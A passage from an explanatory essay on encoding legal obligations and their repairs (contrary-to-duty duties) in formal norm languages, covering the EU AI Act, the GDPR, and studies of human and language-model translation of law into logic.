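This encoding is short because "owes_notice" has no built-in meaning. If another rule produced a duty not to tell the customer, the solver would accept both duties without reporting a conflict. The designer would have to add a rule that makes the two duties incompatible, and more rules to handle deadlines. With an existing solver, the designer doesn't have to build a checker but still has to decide what an obligation is.

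Even new formalisms can lack a place for repair. One example is *Obligation-Producing Actions in Situation Calculus* (Kalala, Kiringa and Yeap, 2026), which presents a method intended for reasoning about legal contracts and illustrates it with a door. Unlocking the door creates an obligation to lock it again, and locking it creates an obligation to notify a manager. Each obligation persists until the agent fulfils it.

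This resembles a chain of repairs, but both duties follow from permissible acts. If the agent never locks the door, the obligation continues, and nothing marks the agent as late or at fault. Kalala and colleagues plan to add violations. They will need to do so carefully because they define obligation as standard deontic logic does, and Chisholm's sentences produce a contradiction in that logic.

### The languages compared

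| | LegalRuleML | ODRL 2.2 | FLAVOR | Situation calculus (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than one repair in a chain | Yes | No | Yes | Future work |
| Deadline for the repair | Through an outside definition | Yes, but its meaning is disputed | Yes | Future work |
| Repeated violations | Depends on the logic chosen | Unclear | Yes, through repeated triggers | Future work |
| Person owed the repair | Auxiliary party | A party named in the duty | Recipient named in the event | No |
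| Repair distinguished from penalty | No | No | No | Future work |
| Permissions | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Formal semantics | None of its own | Drafts for parts of the language | Yes | Yes, for obligations without violations |
| Working checker | Schemas for syntax | Draft rules for evaluators omit repairs | Yes, for logs | Planned |

FLAVOR comes closest to what the disclosure agent needs, but it has no permissions, so it can express that a court order lifts the ban only as a condition inside the ban itself. A company could write its norms in LegalRuleML and translate them into FLAVOR for auditing. Someone would then have to check the translation, since LegalRuleML doesn't define the exact meaning that the translation should preserve.

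The three languages that can express repairs do not distinguish them from penalties. In ODRL's examples, the same two constructs cover anonymising data, paying a charity and accepting surveillance by another department. An agent that reads such a policy can work out what it must do next, but not whether doing it makes amends to anyone.

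## Encoding real laws: what is captured and what is lost

The disclosure agent's three norms are easy to encode because they are short and specify every trigger. Real laws refer to one another, bind several parties and use words such as "appropriate". *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act*, by Lara Lawniczak and Christoph Benzmüller, examines what a logic would need to express such provisions.

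### When one party's failure binds another

The AI Act relies on notified bodies, which are organisations that check whether high-risk AI systems meet its requirements. A public authority designates these bodies, and Article 31 sets out the requirements that they have to meet. Article 36 gives the authority two duties:

- If it has sufficient reason to consider that a body no longer meets the requirements, or is failing to fulfil its obligations, it must investigate without delay.
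- If it concludes that this is the case, it must restrict, suspend or withdraw the body's designation, depending on how serious the failure is.

To express this properly, the operator O must specify who bears each obligation. Otherwise, given "if the body fails, O(withdraw the designation)", a program that advises the body would derive a duty that the body can't fulfil. If nobody withdrew the designation, an auditor couldn't tell from the formula that the authority was at fault. Neither duty requires the notified body to make amends, and for the body, losing its designation is a sanction.

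The words "no longer" make the provision depend on time as well. Article 30 allows an authority to notify only bodies that have satisfied the requirements. Lawniczak and Benzmüller point out that, read strictly, this means a body had to satisfy them at some time before its notification. If it stops meeting them a year later, it has not violated that rule. The duty to investigate is then an ordinary conditional obligation rather than a contrary-to-duty one, and the logic must be able to express "before the notification" to encode this correctly.

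If we instead ignore time and read the requirements as a standing duty, the same body has committed a violation. Lawniczak and Benzmüller offer this as a simplification, but they also treat Article 31 as a source of obligations for the body when they discuss the need for several agents. A lawyer would have to decide between the two readings. The choice determines whether the body's record should show a violation, but it doesn't affect whether the authority must investigate.

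The duty to investigate also depends on what the authority has reason to believe, not on whether the body has failed. Similarly, under Article 20, a provider that considers, or has reason to consider, that its high-risk system doesn't conform to the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. A provider with good but mistaken reasons has this duty even though it has broken no rule. If a system has a fault that nobody could have suspected, its provider has violated the primary duty but doesn't yet have to correct anything.

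### Article 20 in a theorem prover

Lawniczak and Benzmüller encoded part of Article 20 in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, using Carmo and Jones's logic. In English, the encoding is:

1. A high-risk system ought to comply with the requirements.
2. If it doesn't comply, the provider ought to inform the authorities.
3. If it complies, the provider ought not to inform them.
4. This system doesn't comply.

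The tools confirmed that these statements are consistent and derived the duty to inform the authorities. They also found a counterexample to the conclusion that the system ought to kill everyone, which was worth testing because some versions of Carmo and Jones's logic make almost everything obligatory after a violation.

The encoding leaves out much of the provision. It omits the provider's belief and the word "immediately", and it replaces the choice between correcting, withdrawing, disabling and recalling the system with the duty to inform.

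The third statement isn't in the Act. Lawniczak and Benzmüller added it because they considered it implicit, and it gives the example the same form as Chisholm's. They mention a suggestion that "need not" might be more accurate than "must not". With "need not", standard deontic logic would no longer derive a contradiction, because a contradiction requires two opposite duties. It would still produce the pragmatic oddity that the provider ought to comply and also report that it hasn't. So part of the difficulty of encoding this provision comes from how the encoders read it.

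Adding agents was harder. Lawniczak and Benzmüller tried a stit logic with time, but their model finder couldn't find any model of it, presumably because all its models are infinite. They also tried two extensions of Carmo and Jones's logic. The first gave each type of agent its own obligation operator. It worked for contrary-to-duty obligations, but the tool found models with at most two possible worlds, which is too few even for the four combinations in Chisholm's story. The second used a single operator that takes the agent as an input. This would be more flexible, but it didn't handle contrary-to-duty obligations well, and the tool found no model with more than one world. They haven't yet tried to encode time or beliefs, so the duties in Article 36 can't yet be encoded.

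### Encoding by hand

The DAPRECO knowledge base is a larger encoding, with hundreds of rules for the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law. It expresses the rules in an extended version of input/output logic and stores them in LegalRuleML. Nguyen, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026), in *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification*, cite it as a good example of manual encoding, but note that such work takes a lot of time and expertise.

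*Explainability by design* (Cristani, Governatori and colleagues, 2025) measured how long it takes to encode law in defeasible deontic logic. Fourteen people each encoded seven texts from Italian criminal and private law. A page of 1,800 characters took about two hours on average, ranging from 54 minutes to almost three hours. People who considered themselves experts were only slightly faster. At this rate, the Italian Criminal Code, which has about 436,000 characters, would take roughly 480 hours. Test cases would add to this, since they took about as long per character to encode as the law.

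The average error rate was 6%, and Cristani and colleagues conclude that legal coding is reliable. However, they had chosen the fourteen coders from a group of about thirty because those fourteen did well in a trial. The same people encoded both the laws and the test cases, and the researchers expect that the error rate would otherwise have been higher.

One of their examples shows what an encoding can lose even when it gives the expected answer. Article 575 of the Italian code punishes anyone who causes a person's death with at least 21 years in prison. One participant encoded it as:

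- ⇒ not death ⊗ basic punishment
- basic punishment ⇒ imprisonment := 21 years

The minimum sentence has become a fixed one, and the rule no longer mentions who caused the death. The chain also treats prison as a repair, because participants followed guidelines to write punishments as repair chains. Under Governatori and Rotolo's classification, a murderer who serves the sentence is in a sub-ideal situation, like someone who pays an invoice late with interest. This is harmless if a court only wants to know the sentence. But an autonomous agent that used the same rule to choose its actions would treat killing someone and going to prison as an acceptable second-best option.

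The participants tested the article on a story about two brothers. Alberto abuses Mario for years, and Mario finally poisons him with arsenic. In the encoding, one rule infers premeditation from the facts that Mario bought the arsenic and poisoned Alberto, and the program derives life imprisonment. One participant objected that the years of abuse amounted to provocation, which might balance the use of poison but probably not the premeditation. The prover can't settle this disagreement, because it is about what to enter as facts and how much weight to give them.

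### People encode the same law differently

Mistakes in encoded law can affect many people at once. *Encoding legislation* (Witt, Huggins and colleagues, 2023) reports that legal errors in "robodebt", an Australian system for recovering welfare payments, led to hundreds of thousands of wrong debts and a settlement worth more than A$1.8 billion. The study examines whether different people would encode the same statute in the same way.

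Three legally trained research assistants independently encoded parts of Australia's Copyright Act. In the first week, they had no contact with one another. At the start of the second week, they spent two hours agreeing on a list of basic terms, and then worked independently again. A program compared their files before and after a manual clean-up, which standardised names and verb tenses and fixed rules that wouldn't run. The table shows the average similarity between two coders:

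| | Week 1 | Week 2, after agreeing on terms |
|---|---|---|
| Terms, before clean-up | 4% | 58% |
| Terms, after clean-up | 40% | 85% |
| Rules, before clean-up | 0% | 1% |
| Rules, after clean-up | 17% | 39% |

The meeting and the clean-up both seem to have helped a lot. But there were only three coders, and they encoded different sections each week, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the meeting. Even at the end, most of the rules didn't match.

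Some of these differences are harmless. One section gives copyright owners an exclusive right over works "other than a computer program". One coder put "not a computer program" in the rule's condition, while another wrote a general rule with a stronger exception. The program counted the two encodings as different, although they lead to the same conclusions about the right.

Other differences between the encodings change the law's meaning. The Act lists matters to which "regard shall be had" when deciding whether someone has used a work fairly. Two coders encoded these as obligations, but the third encoded them as plain facts. If the Act had a remedy for ignoring these matters, the third coder's version would never trigger it, because a fact can't be violated.

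In *An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology*, Bhuiyan, Governatori and Saqi (2025) used fixed patterns for naming terms, such as subject–predicate–object, to try to increase agreement. For example, "copyright subsists in the work" becomes a single term built from "copyright", "subsist" and "work". They report a significant improvement over the earlier experiment. The patterns still leave some choice because, according to the paper, "the author was a qualified person" fits two patterns and can produce two different terms.

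More agreement doesn't guarantee a correct encoding, because three people can make the same mistake. In Australia, only the courts can settle what a statute means, and they do so only when someone brings a dispute. Witt and colleagues therefore recommend that coders also check each provision against its context, its purpose and the relevant case law. *From Rules as Code to Mindset Strategies and Aligned Interpretive Approaches* (Burdon, Huggins and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar shift among researchers, who once saw encoding as literal translation and now increasingly question that view.

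### Language models as translators

If encoding a page takes a person two hours, it is tempting to give the job to a language model. Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025), in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, tested this on the complaint-handling sections of Australia's Telecommunications Consumer Protections Code. Experts had already encoded these sections in 52 rules. A model's rule counted as a match if it had the same meaning as an expert rule, including its conditions:

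| Model and method | Rules produced | Matches | Share of the 52 expert rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, one passage at a time | 57 | 36 | 69% |
| GPT-4o, one passage at a time | 47 | 32 | 62% |
| GPT-4o, all passages at once | 36 | 29 | 56% |
| GPT-4o, after extra training on similar passages | 45 | 36 | 69% |

The models never confused obligations, permissions and prohibitions in these tests. Some apparent errors were improvements. For instance, the code requires a supplier to explain its priorities to a customer who asks for urgent treatment. The experts had left this out, so models that included it lost points. These models are well behind the best ones available at the end of 2026, so the scores probably underestimate what models can do now.

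The kinds of error are more informative than the scores. A supplier may close a complaint if the customer consents or if the supplier has complied with certain other clauses. The models created a sensible term for "has complied with clause 8.2.1(c)", but their rules for that clause never produced the term, so the permission based on compliance with it could never apply. The models also used several names for one idea, such as "resolvable in 15 days" and "resolved by 15 days", which a prover treats as unrelated.

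Errors like these would be especially harmful for repairs. A duty that begins when someone violates another norm has to refer to that norm. If the two rules use different terms for the violation, the program never derives the repair and doesn't alert the user. The experiment doesn't show how often this would happen. Horner and colleagues gave the models symbols for obligations, permissions and prohibitions but none for ⊗, and allowed only one conclusion per rule, so the models couldn't write a chain.

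Nguyen and colleagues found another weakness that affects repairs. In their system, one language model writes a short case about an article of the GDPR, along with a formal rule and a list of facts. Four others check the result and send it back until its average score is high enough. Of the 400 examples that passed, human reviewers selected 120 that seemed especially clear and sorted them into good and bad. Because of this selection, the examples can show what goes wrong, but not how often.

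The models did well when a law listed explicit conditions. In one case, a fitness app refuses to give a customer her data in a usable format, and the encoding correctly implies that she has a right to the data whether or not the company respects that right. But the models did badly when a violation consisted of not doing something, because they often failed to record the omission as a fact. The disclosure agent's second violation, not telling the customer before midnight, is of this type. If no fact records the missed notice, the duty to stop and report may never begin.

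They also sometimes applied an exception to the wrong party. In another case, an occupational health provider may lawfully process employees' medical data, and the employer's personnel department wants to use it for planning. The encoding treated the programme as one unit and allowed both uses. The four checking models had approved this rule, which is internally consistent but legally wrong. As with the duties in Article 36, the encoding needed to record which party was doing what.

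*Executable Governance for AI* (2025) describes a system for turning policy documents into rules and reports similar failures. Its models sometimes dropped qualifiers, lost track of nested exceptions and confused "may", "should" and "shall".

### The effect of "should"

A model that relies too much on words such as "must" or "should" will find duties where there are none. Park, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Deontological Keyword Bias*, gave six language models everyday sentences that express no obligation, and then the same sentences with such words added. The models classified at most 4% of the original sentences as obligations, but between 54% and 98% of the altered ones, depending on the model. On average, "must" had this effect in 86% of cases and "should" in 79%.

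People react to these words too, but less strongly. On a scale from 0 to 5, the average human rating of how clearly a sentence expressed an obligation rose from 1.9 to 3.3, while GPT-4o's rose from 0.1 to 4.9. Park and colleagues found the same pattern when they asked directly about obligations. This check matters because the main test asked whether a sentence was "deontic", which is arguably true of any sentence with "should". Giving the models worked examples together with explicit reasoning reduced the bias.

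The opposite error, missing a real obligation, may matter more for repairs. When Park and colleagues tested sentences that describe obligations without a modal word, GPT-4o recognised only 6% of them, although two of the smaller models recognised at least 90%. Laws often state the consequences of a violation without such words. The Italian article on homicide, for example, says that the killer "is punished". A translator that looks for "shall" could find the primary duty and miss the consequence of violating it.

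Translation errors can also carry over into an agent's training. Alcaraz describes a pipeline that runs from the norms of stakeholders, such as users and manufacturers, to a trained reinforcement learning agent. Advisors representing the stakeholders exchange arguments about whether a norm applies in the agent's situation, and the agent learns under their supervision. Since writing these arguments by hand is laborious, an algorithm extracts the reasons that suspend a norm or bring it back into force, which covers exceptions and exceptions to exceptions. To handle repairs, the pipeline would also need the information that the norm applied and the agent violated it. If the encoded norms don't link the violation to the repair, the agent won't be trained to make amends.

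### Terms that somebody has to interpret

Even a perfect translation leaves some questions open. Article 33 of the GDPR is a real counterpart to the disclosure agent's norms. It requires an organisation to report a personal data breach to the supervisory authority without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. A report made after 72 hours must include the reasons for the delay.

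The "breach" here is a breach of security, which can happen to an organisation that has broken no law. The duty to report is therefore not always a contrary-to-duty obligation, just as a notified body that no longer meets the requirements may not have violated anything. The rest of the article has a structure that a norm language can express, but each part also contains something that a program can't read from a log:

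| Part of the duty | What a program can check | What someone has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | When a security alert arrived | When the organisation became aware of a breach |
| Exception | Whether someone recorded an assessment of the risk | Whether a risk was unlikely |
| Deadline | Whether 72 hours have passed | Whether an earlier report was feasible, and whether the delay was undue |
| After a late report | Whether the report includes reasons | Whether the reasons are good ones |

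Amends are harder to encode, because a program can check that a customer received €50 but not that €50 was proportionate to the harm. A legislature can avoid this problem by fixing the amount, as statutory damages do, though some people will then receive too little or too much. A program can also check that a message contains an apology, but not that the apology is sincere, and it may not even be clear what sincerity would mean for a software agent. A drafter could instead require an accurate account of what happened and of the steps the company has taken to prevent a recurrence.

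Lawniczak and Benzmüller suggest fuzzy logic for vague terms, which gives statements a degree of truth between 0 and 1. A program could then represent that a 60-hour delay is worse than a 10-hour one. But a repair duty either begins or doesn't, so somebody still has to decide how undue a delay must be to count as a violation.

A more practical reply is that the program can check the triggers, deadlines and chains, and pass these questions to a person. Witt and colleagues' coders prepared for this by marking vague terms with an asterisk and adding notes for whoever would interpret them, such as a note to consult the case law on "reporting news". Once the person answers, the program can treat the answer as a fact and work out what follows.

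This division of labour suits an auditor who reviews a log the next day. It is harder for an agent that has to act, because waiting for someone to decide whether a delay is undue makes the delay longer. The designer needs to specify what the agent does in the meantime. When the repair is easy and harmless, such as telling a customer about a disclosure, the agent should probably do it at once and leave the question of fault for later. Paying compensation or deleting data may be hard to undo, so it makes more sense to wait.

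The person's answer is also provisional. According to Witt and colleagues, Australian courts can't rule in advance on how a statute applies, so a court may later disagree. The program should therefore store who made the judgement and why, so that someone can revise it and any duties that followed from it.

Finally, the program can refer a question about a vague term to a person only if the encoding keeps that term. If a translator shortens "report without undue delay" to "report", as the models in *Executable Governance for AI* might when they drop a qualifier, no vague term is left to mark. The program would then accept a report that arrived a year late without anyone judging whether the delay was justified.
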